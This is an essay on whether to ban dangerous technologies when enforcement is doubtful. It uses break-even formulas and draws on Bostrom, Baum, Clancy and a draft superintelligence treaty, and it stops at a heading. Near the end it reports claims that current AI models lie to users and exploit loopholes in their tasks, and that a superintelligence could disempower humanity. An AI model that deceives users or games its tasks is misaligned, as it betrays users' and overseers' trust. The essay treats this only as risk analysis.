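# When to prohibit a dangerous technology if the ban may not be enforceable

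## The choice between prohibiting a dangerous technology and accepting it

A prohibition, or ban, on a technology forbids everyone it covers to develop, hold or use it. The alternative is acceptance, which means letting developers go ahead under ordinary regulation and with ordinary defences. With most hazardous inventions, a society can start with acceptance and tighten the law after the first accidents. That approach doesn't work when a single failure could kill a large share of humanity or end civilization, because nobody may be left to learn from it. This favours a ban, but a ban has two problems. Somebody may build the technology anyway, and people may lose protection that the technology might have given them against some other catastrophe.

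### What a ban forbids and what acceptance involves

Bans differ in what they target. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* collects examples from margarine to nuclear weapons. Some bans cut off money. A 1996 US law stopped federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, though private donors and some states continued to fund stem cell work. Most countries forbid human reproductive cloning outright. Other rules forbid only use. A 1995 protocol bars armies from using lasers designed to blind people, and a 1977 convention similarly bars hostile modification of the weather. A ban on use leaves the knowledge in place, so a government that changes its mind can act quickly. A ban on research restricts more, but it also stops a lot of harmless work.

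*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these targets in one draft treaty. The treaty would forbid training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips together outside a monitored building (16 cost roughly $500,000 in 2025), and some research would become illegal. People could go on using existing AI systems. Governments would therefore have to negotiate what even a strict ban allows.

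Accepting a dangerous technology also takes work. Engineers can make the technology itself safer, as they did in the 1960s with locks that keep unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. They can also build defences against it, such as vaccines against a whole class of pathogens, or find a less risky substitute. Sandberg favours speeding up such protective technologies, partly because new funding meets less resistance than a ban. The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on predicting how research will be used. Soviet military censors judged the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar to be of no significance and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber.

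### Three recurring cases

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) worries that governments, terrorist groups and eventually lone individuals could design viruses far deadlier than natural ones, as AI lowers the skill required. Slowing the underlying science would mean giving up very large gains in health and income. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

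Stratospheric geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, says its largest danger may be an abrupt halt, because the particles drop out within about five to ten years and temperatures would then rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without it. One determined actor could impose its effects on everyone, but going without it would mean giving up a fairly cheap way to avoid heat that, in some scenarios, people could not survive without air conditioning.

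Superintelligent AI means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The fear is that such a system would pursue goals its makers did not intend and disempower or kill humanity. The most likely builders are companies in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points to benefits that a ban would forgo: cures for disease and ageing, and help against other threats such as war and bioweapons.

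### What makes a ban enforceable

Enforceability is the probability that nobody builds the technology during the period in question once governments adopt a ban. It depends first on whether the forbidden activity is visible. Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and conspicuous infrastructure, and tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in small places. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and costly plants, but nothing in physics guaranteed that. The possibility that some future weapon will need neither motivates Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

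Whether a ban on superintelligence could be enforced is disputed. Baum, writing in 2014, thought that any sufficiently powerful computer might be enough to build it, which would make a ban close to hopeless without giving up much of modern computing. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic because frontier training now takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so their proposed treaty also restricts research, which leaves fewer traces than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore treats checking research as a separate problem from counting chips.

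Visibility helps only if inspectors find a violation soon enough to respond. In the 1980s the American arms-control negotiator Paul Nitze, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, defined a treaty as verifiable if the United States could detect any militarily significant breach "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a similar American standard. Under this standard, a small breach can go unnoticed without much harm if it takes a long time to grow into a large one. The standard is far harder to meet when a single hidden success is enough to cause the harm that the ban is meant to prevent.

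The Congressional Research Service treats monitoring and analysis as technical work but regards the decision that a violation has occurred as essentially political, because the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt. A government that finds a violation can complain, adjust its own forces, or leave the treaty and deploy whatever it thinks it needs. That last response makes sense for missiles, where matching the violator restores the balance, but not for a technology that endangers everyone including its owner, because a second copy only adds to the danger. The response to such a technology has to stop the project, so the draft superintelligence treaty provides for sanctions and, if necessary, for disrupting the work.

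Enforcers can stop an attempt only if the activity leaves a trace, inspectors find it in time, and someone intervenes. Suppose each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones have. Enforcers then stop about 73% of attempts. If five groups try independently, and each would succeed if left alone, the chance that the ban holds is 0.73 to the fifth power, or about 21%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the number of people who want the technology matters as much as the quality of the policing. Sandberg attributes the apparent success of the ban on human cloning to very low demand. Inspections can also reduce the number of attempts by making cheating slower and more expensive.

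### Technology risk and background risk

Even a perfectly enforceable ban might be a mistake, depending on how dangerous the world is without the technology. Technology risk is the chance that building or deploying the technology causes a catastrophe. Background risk is the chance of catastrophe from all other sources while the technology is absent. In the simplest picture, people face technology risk once, when the technology arrives, and background risk every year. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* makes nearly the same distinction, which it credits to Bostrom: a "step risk" comes with a transition, whereas a "state risk" grows with time spent in a given condition. An asteroid impact is a state risk, more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year for it to happen in.

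If the yearly background risk is *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵀ. Baum cites an estimate of 0.1% to 1% a year for nuclear war. If the rate stays constant, the risk over a century is about 10% to 63%. A small yearly risk can therefore add up to more than a large one-time risk if the wait is long enough.

What counts as a catastrophe matters a great deal, though. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a figure of only about 1 in 1,000 per century for a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. With background risks that small, delay appears to add little danger. The same essay estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut AI risk by about 1% and add 0.0001% of natural risk. The 1% figure depends on how much safer a year's delay would make AI, which nobody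 has measured. The comparison also changes once the background risks include engineered pathogens, for which estimates vary widely. In a forecasting tournament that Clancy uses, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within a five-year span by 2100, while subject experts gave about 10%. The two groups were much further apart on extinction, with the experts' implied yearly risk some 140 times higher.

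Treating technology risk as a one-time risk fits superintelligence best. The means to engineer a pathogen would remain available after their invention, and Clancy models the result as a lasting jump in yearly risk. Geoengineering is dangerous for as long as the spraying must continue, possibly centuries. For such technologies, the technology risk has to cover the whole period under comparison, because counting only the risk at arrival would give too low a figure.

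A dangerous technology can add a new risk while reducing existing ones, because the power that makes it dangerous may also be useful against other dangers. Bostrom compares superintelligence to heart surgery, which might kill the patient today but could remove a disease that would probably kill the patient later. Geoengineering would reduce the harm from warming, but it could make a war or pandemic worse, because if either stopped the spraying, rapid heating would hit a population already in trouble. Baum calls this a double catastrophe and thinks it could conceivably end in extinction.

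### Two early statements of the problem

In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that advances in energy, communications and control had become too large in scale for their effects to stay within any one country. He nevertheless considered holding back particular technologies a false solution. Useful and harmful techniques are so closely related, he argued, that any attempt to separate them would fail within about a decade; military secrecy, the nearest precedent, had worked for perhaps five years. This closeness also creates a "competitive premium on infringement", since whoever breaks the ban gains a military advantage. A ban would therefore have to be worldwide, but an authority able to enforce it could exist only after countries had settled their disputes. Most importantly,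 he thought industrial civilization would not accept such a restraint unless the disasters it feared had already happened. He concluded that "for progress there is no cure" and placed what hope he had in patient day-to-day judgment.

The first argument is weaker than it looks. Von Neumann insisted that a separation made for safety would have to be permanent, which would make a five-year separation worthless. Clancy replies that several years in which protective technologies get ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable, particularly if AI is about to transform society. Von Neumann's weather forecast has also held up poorly. He expected large-scale intervention in the climate within a few decades and was sure that states would exploit it once they could. Yet militarily useful weather modification still does not exist, more than forty years after the 1977 convention, though the convention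 may have had little to do with this, since the early methods barely worked. The argument about infringement is harder to answer, because it depends only on rivalry and a military use.

Baum asks whether humanity should want the technology at all. A "great downside dilemma" is a choice about whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it succeeded but might destroy civilization if it failed. Physicists faced one in 1945, when some feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this exceptionally unlikely and went ahead, though they noted that more work was desirable. Baum compares such choices to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, which a healthy and comfortable person would refuse but a sick and penniless one might consider.

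The choice therefore depends heavily on how bad things would be without the technology. If civilization could endure the worst of ordinary warming but not an abrupt halt to geoengineering, Baum thinks it may be best to abstain, however painful the warming and however unlikely the halt. In his example for superintelligent AI, launching it carries a 50% chance that it kills everyone, while not launching it carries a 60% chance that humanity dies out from something else. Judged only by the odds of survival, launching is the better choice if success removes the other threats. Reducing poverty, emissions or the danger of war also helps guard against the risky technology, because it makes the gamble less tempting.

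Baum's example treats humanity as a single player who can put the gun down, but von Neumann's point was that there are many players, each of whom may gain by picking it up. The 60% figure applies only if abstaining works, so a real comparison must also include the probability that a ban holds. Below some break-even probability, acceptance does better. If governments adopt a ban and somebody breaks it, people face the technology risk anyway, after living with the background risk in the meantime, and the builder may be whoever cared least about the ban.

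## How the chance of enforcement enters the decision

Break-even enforceability depends on how people would fare under acceptance, under a ban that holds, and under a ban that fails. The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. It compares policies only by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe over a fixed period, say fifty years.

### The break-even formula

That chance is *A* under acceptance, *H* under a ban that holds, and *F* under a ban that fails, meaning that governments adopt it but somebody builds the technology anyway. Enforceability, *e*, is the probability that the ban holds. The overall chance under a ban is therefore the weighted average *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*, and the ban is the better choice when this average is larger than *A*.

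Usually people have in mind a situation where *A* lies between *F* and *H*. A ban then gains *H* − *A* if it holds and loses *A* − *F* if it fails, so it is worth adopting when *e*(*H* − *A*) is greater than (1 − *e*)(*A* − *F*). Solving for *e* gives the threshold:

break-even *e* = (*A* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)

If failure would cost twice as much as success would gain, for example, the ban has to hold more than two times in three.

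Suppose that under acceptance the technology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe but lowers background risk from 5% to 2%. Then *A* = 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882. If a ban holds, background risk stays at 5% and enforcement adds a 1% risk, perhaps because a dispute over inspections starts a war, so *H* = 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405. If the ban fails, the technology risk is 20%, including any harm from enforcement. This assumes that people who break a ban take less care than those who would otherwise have built the technology. The technology still gives its usual protection, so *F* = 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784. The break-even enforceability is (*A* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*) = 0.098 / 0.1565, or about 63%.

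If this ban held, it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 11.8% to about 6%. But with a 60% chance of holding, it would do slightly worse than acceptance.

The threshold is very sensitive to the other inputs. In the table, *A* stays at 0.882 while two of the risks vary.

| Background risk without the technology | Technology risk under a failed ban | *H* | *F* | When a ban does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
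| 5% | 20% | 0.9405 | 0.784 | *e* above about 63% |
| 5% | 12% | 0.9405 | 0.862 | *e* above about 25% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.9405 | 0.902 | at any *e* |
| 15% | 20% | 0.8415 | 0.784 | never |
| 15% | 8% | 0.8415 | 0.902 | *e* below about 33% |

### When a failed ban does no harm

If the technology risk under a failed ban is 8% and the background risk is 5%, *F* is higher than *A*, so there is no threshold and the ban is worth adopting however weak the enforcement. The technology risk could be this low if the ban delays the technology long enough for engineers to make it safer.

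A common objection to bans is that someone else will build the technology anyway. In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, Douglas imagines a scientist deciding whether to find out how a flu virus could become airborne. The research has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000, so on average it results in a net loss of 2,500 lives. Douglas first assumes that nobody else would do the work, then points out that in real cases somebody might, so abstaining is also a gamble. Suppose there is an 80% chance that another team produces the same knowledge with the same consequences. Abstaining then saves 500 lives on average instead of 2,500, but it is still the right choice. The objection succeeds only if the other builder is more dangerous than the one who held back, or if the ban's drawbacks outweigh its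 reduced benefit.

Even for a single technology, a failed ban could be better or worse than no ban. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower racing to build very advanced AI, with assumed inputs that give an 80% chance of catastrophe if both go at full speed. If the leader alone caps its monthly risk, the chance rises to 97%, because the cap slows the leader late in the race and lets the follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous. If the leader alone pauses for a year and puts the freed computing power into safety research, the chance falls to 29%. Both results assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. The timing of a delay and what people do during it can therefore matter as much as whether everyone complies.

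### When even a perfect ban is a mistake

With a 15% background risk and a 20% technology risk under a failed ban, *H* and *F* are both below *A*. Better enforcement can't justify this ban, because even a successful ban would leave the world more dangerous than acceptance would.

High background risk also limits how much a ban can achieve. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), the physician John Sotos supposes that people able to engineer pandemics give civilization a 99% chance of ending within twenty years. A murderous superintelligence could then add at most one percentage point to the risk, so banning superintelligence could reduce the risk by at most one point. Sotos concludes that the biological threat should come first. He treats superintelligence only as another possible attacker. If it could also stop the other attackers, banning it would look even worse.

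In the last row of the table, *H* is below *A* but *F* is above it, so the ban beats acceptance only if it will probably fail. A ban that fails gives some time to make the technology safer and then lets the technology protect people, whereas a ban that lasts leaves them exposed to the 15% background risk for the whole period. The sensible policy is to treat the ban as a delay and plan for its end, not to enforce it badly on purpose.

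*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* proposes continuing such a delay as long as another year lowers the risk from the technology by more than it adds to other risks. The essay's guess is that each year of delay lowers AI risk by one percentage point, far more than the 0.003 points a year that nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters together add. Engineered pandemics and other dangers from future technologies, some of them unforeseen, add about 8% over the century, but that is still less than 0.1 points a year if spread evenly. On these figures, delay would keep reducing total risk for quite a while. But the easiest safety problems will probably be solved first, and at some point another year of waiting would add more risk than it removes.

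### The number of possible makers

Enforceability depends heavily on how many people could build the technology. Suppose *n* makers try independently and each has a 5% chance of evading enforcement. The ban holds only if all of them fail, so the chance that it holds is *e* = 0.95ⁿ. With five makers, that chance is 77%, which is above the 63% threshold. With 100 makers, it is below 1%. The ban does better than acceptance only if there are nine makers or fewer. To reach the threshold against 100 makers, enforcers would have to cut each maker's chance of evasion to about 0.47%.

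The chance that someone causes a catastrophe grows with time as well as with the number of people able to cause one. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, considers *E* people who each have a probability *P* per year of triggering something that ends civilization. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*) raised to the power *Ey*, and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years. In his later paper, Sotos calculates a median of 231 years for 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year. With 30,000, the median is 23 years. To see how large *E* might become, Sotos counted the scientists who had published at least five papers involving genetic techniques in eight years, and found about 180,000. At the same individual odds, the median would be less than four years. This last figure describes a hypothetical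 future in which someone has discovered a technique for ending civilization and all of these scientists could use it.

These calculations also assume that the makers' chances are independent, which is often doubtful. Suppose an inspection method has a 50% chance of working perfectly, and otherwise each maker has a 10% chance of getting past it. Each maker's overall chance of evasion is still 5%. But with 100 makers, the ban now has about a 50% chance of holding, instead of less than 1%, because the method may stop all of them at once. A ban can therefore hold even when there are many makers, but enforcers need a method that works against nearly all of them, such as control over an ingredient that everyone needs. If even one person is determined and able to get past the controls, *e* is zero, however well the method works on others.

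The number of makers matters even if none of them is reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want the common good but make honest errors about whether an action would serve it. In one example, the action's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, so each agent has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. They also describe a case in which one of twenty countries capable of geoengineering goes ahead although the other nineteen decide against it. If each country had the same 16% chance of error, the chance that at least one of the twenty would go ahead would be about 97%.

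Agents who understand the problem can compensate by acting only when the expected benefit looks large. In a version of the example with four agents, Bostrom and colleagues find that each should hold back unless its own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. If scientists or governments did this, fewer would try to break the ban, and it would become more enforceable without extra policing.

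The number of makers can also grow while a ban is in force. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that as AI systems need less computing power, more groups become able to violate an agreement and enforcement becomes more expensive. They expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first measure to stop working, or reach its "enforcement breaking point", because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. Leaving anyone out of the ban has a similar effect. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the ban on everyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

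### Harms that grow with use

This applies to technologies where a single success is enough to cause the harm. Douglas describes a scenario set in 2030 in which synthetic viruses can be made cheaply on obsolete laboratory machines. One malevolent person with one machine could produce enough vaccine-resistant smallpox to devastate humanity, so stopping 99 such people out of 100 would achieve very little.

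Chemicals that damage the ozone layer are different, because the harm grows with the amount people release. If 100 factories of equal size make such a chemical and each independently evades a ban with probability 5%, then on average five keep producing and the ban removes 95% of the harm. If one maker is enough to cause the full harm, a ban on 100 possible makers with the same evasion rate fails about 99% of the time. A record of high compliance with ordinary environmental or safety rules is therefore weak evidence that a ban will work when a single violator can defeat it. Many technologies fall somewhere between. For example, each additional country with nuclear weapons makes a nuclear war more likely but not certain, so a ban that keeps the number low is still useful.

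In *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, Herzog finds a similar split in an economic model of AI. For ordinary risks, the best policy in the model is a trade-off that depends on how intensively people use the technology. For existential risks, the best policy is either prohibition or no restriction at all. The simple formula above also gives only all-or-nothing answers, but intermediate answers reappear once governments can decide how hard to enforce a ban.

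### How much enforcement to choose

Governments partly choose *e*. More inspectors, wider surveillance and harsher penalties all make a ban more likely to hold, but they also increase the harm it does. We can compare three regimes using the original numbers. A light one adds a 1% risk of catastrophe through enforcement and holds 70% of the time. A stricter one adds 3% and holds 85%. A lockdown, with enough monitoring and force to cover every possible maker, adds 10% and holds 98%. If these harms occur whether or not the ban holds, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 89.4% under the light regime, 89.9% under the stricter one and 85.2% under the lockdown, compared with 88.2% under acceptance.

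The lockdown is the most enforceable of these bans but also the worst choice. In this example, once enforcement adds more than about 7% to the risk, even a ban that is certain to hold does worse than acceptance. It is therefore a mistake to ask how enforceable a ban is without also asking what kind of enforcement would make it so. A critic might point out that the light version would fail and the lockdown would be intolerable, while a supporter describes a version in between.

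Enforcement also has downsides other than the risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed superintelligence treaty would cost industry and investors money, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think it would create fewer than the current course of AI development.

Gan works out how much monitoring two rival countries would agree to pay for. If monitoring uncovers a secret project at an average rate of *m* times per month, and the other side can still respond for *w* months, the chance of a timely discovery is 1 − exp(−*mw*). Each additional unit of monitoring therefore adds less to that chance than the one before.

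In Gan's main example, the response window is twelve months at the start, and a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. At that chance, complying is at least as attractive as cheating, because a government that gets caught falls back into an expensive and dangerous race. If every government reasons this way, nobody cheats and the ban holds. A government that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. The same monitoring could therefore produce an enforceability near 100% or near 32%, depending on whether potential makers respond to incentives. States often do, but a terrorist group that wants a catastrophe may not.

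Catching nearly every cheater takes far more monitoring than deterring a rational rival. By Gan's formula, reducing a cheater's chance of success from 68% to 5% would take nearly eight times as much. But the two countries in the example would not pay for even twice the monitoring that deterrence requires, because that much would use up everything they gain from cooperating.

The price of monitoring therefore affects whether a ban is possible. At Gan's baseline price, cooperation is sustainable for about 19 months of a planned three-year pause. Halving the price extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project started later would catch up faster. After two years, the response window shrinks to 5.7 months, and monitoring that would have caught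 32% of secret projects at the start would catch only about 17%. Gan chose the governments' payoffs for illustration, so the exact timings mean little. The general pattern, that a ban with a fixed enforcement budget becomes less enforceable each year if the technology keeps getting easier to build, is more credible.

### What a ban gives up

A technology may also do good besides preventing catastrophes, such as curing diseases or raising incomes. One way to include this is to suppose that having the technology makes the future better by a fraction *b* if no catastrophe happens. Acceptance is then worth *A*(1 + *b*), a failed ban is worth *F*(1 + *b*), and a ban that holds is still worth *H*. With *b* at 5%, the original break-even enforceability rises from 63% to about 88%. If *b* is above about 6.6%, no ban is worth adopting.

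Whether 5% is a lot depends on what a catastrophe would destroy. If it would end a future that might otherwise last millions of years, the harm from going even a century without some major medical advance could be a tiny fraction of that loss. For someone who counts only people alive today, the lost benefits could easily exceed 5%, since many of those people might die waiting for a cure.

Clancy finds the same dependence when asking whether to speed up science, given that it may also enable engineered pandemics. If civilization is safe, the benefits outweigh the dangers as long as the dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to yearly mortality, and the forecasts Clancy trusts most are well below that. The result is much less clear if extinction is possible. With the subject experts' forecasts, one version of the model favours not speeding up science if the future is worth more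 than 100 years of current human welfare. With the much lower forecasts from people who have a good forecasting record, the future would have to be worth enormously more to justify the same conclusion. Clancy considers the pace of research in general, and a ban on one dangerous line of work would give up much less of the benefit of science.

### What the model leaves out

In the formula, a ban either holds or fails over a whole period, so its chance of holding depends on how long the period is. A ban with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. The break-even enforceability of 63% in the original example is based on the ban failing immediately if it fails at all, so that people have the technology's protection from the beginning. If the ban failed halfway through, they would spend half the period without that protection,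 and the break-even enforceability would rise to about 65%. But a late failure could lower it if people had used the time to make the technology safer.

A ban also has to be adopted before it can be enforced. A campaign for one may fail after using up political support that could have gone to safety standards. Bostrom and colleagues point out that their problem also works in reverse when every member of a group has to agree. If a treaty takes effect only once all its signatories ratify it, one government can block it by misjudging its value. Requiring more countries to join before a ban takes effect may therefore make it easier to enforce but less likely to happen.

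The model counts every catastrophe as equally bad, whether it is a war that kills a tenth of humanity or a pathogen that kills everyone. It also ignores fairness, such as whether the people who would bear the risk would also get the benefits. Douglas doubts that any single scale captures everything that matters in such choices, and suggests treating expected value as an imperfect indicator that other considerations can sometimes outweigh.

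Finally, nobody knows the probabilities precisely. Uncertainty about *e* alone is easy to handle. If a ban is equally likely to be 30% or 90% enforceable, the formula can use the average, 60%. This shortcut fails when the same unknown fact affects several inputs. If the technology turns out to be easy to build in secret, for example, the ban is more likely to fail and the person who breaks it may also be more dangerous. Douglas adds that people misjudge extreme outcomes in ways they may not notice. Expected value also treats an even gamble between a large gain and an equally large loss as no better or worse than doing nothing, but Douglas points out that someone may reasonably turn it down.

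## The case for prohibiting when enforcement is doubtful

Supporters of a ban often concede that it might fail, but argue that accepting the technology could be even worse. They also argue that governments can make a ban easier to enforce by preparing early, and that rivals may cooperate once they understand the danger.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than particular care. He argues that if someone does draw one, we can't put it back, because we cannot "un-invent" a technology.

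Bostrom's main example is an alternative history with "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, but Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that case, Szilard could ask other physicists to keep quiet, but he would have to tell them the secret to persuade them. If the US government shut down university physics departments, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would figure it out. Foreign scientists would eventually make the same discovery.

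Governments might then try to confiscate the ingredients. Eliminating metal would be hopeless, so they would seize glass and batteries, using informants, police raids and perhaps on-the-spot executions. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb.

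The ban fails in this story because of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which he says describes the present world. States can't police well enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. They also have no reliable way to solve global problems together when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have very different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

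Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which preventive policing and global governance are limited and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because many people would accept drastic measures to prevent disasters much smaller than extinction. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it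 is false.

Weapons that are easy to make are only one source of vulnerability. A technology might also give governments a strong reason to strike first, or give billions of people a reason to do small harms that add up, as in a much worse version of global warming. It might also be more dangerous than careful people believe. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that they made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

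### Policing, governance and timing

Bostrom favours giving up particular lines of research, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't make up for making bombs easier to build. He also suggests partial protections, such as background checks for laboratory staff and a rule that only a few closely monitored companies may make synthetic DNA. He doesn't want to ban technology in general. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks success would be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently.

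These measures would cover only some black balls. Bostrom argues that a general defence would require police who can stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. Both are needed because a government with perfect control of its own citizens could still build the weapon itself, and a country that refused to monitor its citizens could be home to the person who releases a deadly virus. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that software monitors continuously. It would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world output.

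He stops short of recommending this. He acknowledges that it could help a despotic government stay in power, and he leaves open whether it would be good on balance. He concludes only that a possible black ball is one more reason to strengthen policing and global governance. The hypothesis therefore gives more support to making bans enforceable than to adopting weak ones.

It also gives a reason to start before a particular danger appears. A surveillance system takes years to build and a treaty can take decades, but the world might have only hours or days to respond if a biology paper accidentally revealed an easy way to kill millions. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, though Bostrom admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

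### Doubts about the hypothesis

In a 2018 reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that one person working alone can kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. Hanson also quotes Sandberg, who looked at an index of weapon lethality. The index rises extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

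This is good evidence against the claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable, but Bostrom doesn't make that claim. A single discovery could be enough, and past trends might give no warning of it. Some of the evidence has changed since 2018. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the AI company Anthropic had found hacking abilities in its Mythos model that matched those of a nation state. This finding measures what a model can do, not what small groups have done with it, so it isn't the data series Hanson asked for. But it makes a sudden jump easier to imagine.

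Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Unlikely but extreme scenarios can favour less governance as well as more, and they are very hard to weigh against each other. One that favours less is a world government that turns bad and never falls, which Bostrom mentions but doesn't try to weigh.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. Drawing balls is random, whereas engineers develop technologies in steps that mostly build on what already exists. Researchers could therefore map which technologies lead to which others, find the dangerous ones in advance, and leave them alone. Bostrom partly agrees, since he allows that some balls might have a texture that hints at their colour. A good map would make narrow bans much more practical. It could also help people looking for dangerous technologies, and Bostrom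 notes that studying a risk sometimes increases it by producing dangerous information.

Ćirković also wants to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarian regimes and ideologies, which he thinks radicalize many of its members. If so, intrusive surveillance might create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch. But Bostrom estimates that even halving the residual would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only about 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number could be anywhere from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is a shift of only 0.3 of a tenfold range, so it changes the outcome about 5% of the time.

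### The argument for halting superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its builders. Scher and colleagues also expect making such AI safe to be hard, because an automated training process shapes an AI by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can reliably read the AI's goals from those numbers or set them by hand. They add that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts, and that harder problems will probably appear only once systems are so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure.

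If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a ban improves humanity's odds even if it is very unlikely to hold. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe if it accepts the technology, 4% if it tries a ban that fails, and 90% if the ban holds. Trying the ban is then the better choice if its chance of holding is greater than 0.01 / 0.86, or just over 1%.

Scher and colleagues also make a case to people who are less pessimistic. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and they point out that regulators take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But an unacceptable risk isn't enough to justify a ban that may fail. In the main example of the previous section, accepting the technology also carried a 10% risk, and a ban needed about a 63% chance of holding to be worth adopting. Someone who believes the 10% figure needs a further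 reason to support a ban, such as evidence that a failed one would do little harm.

### The draft agreement

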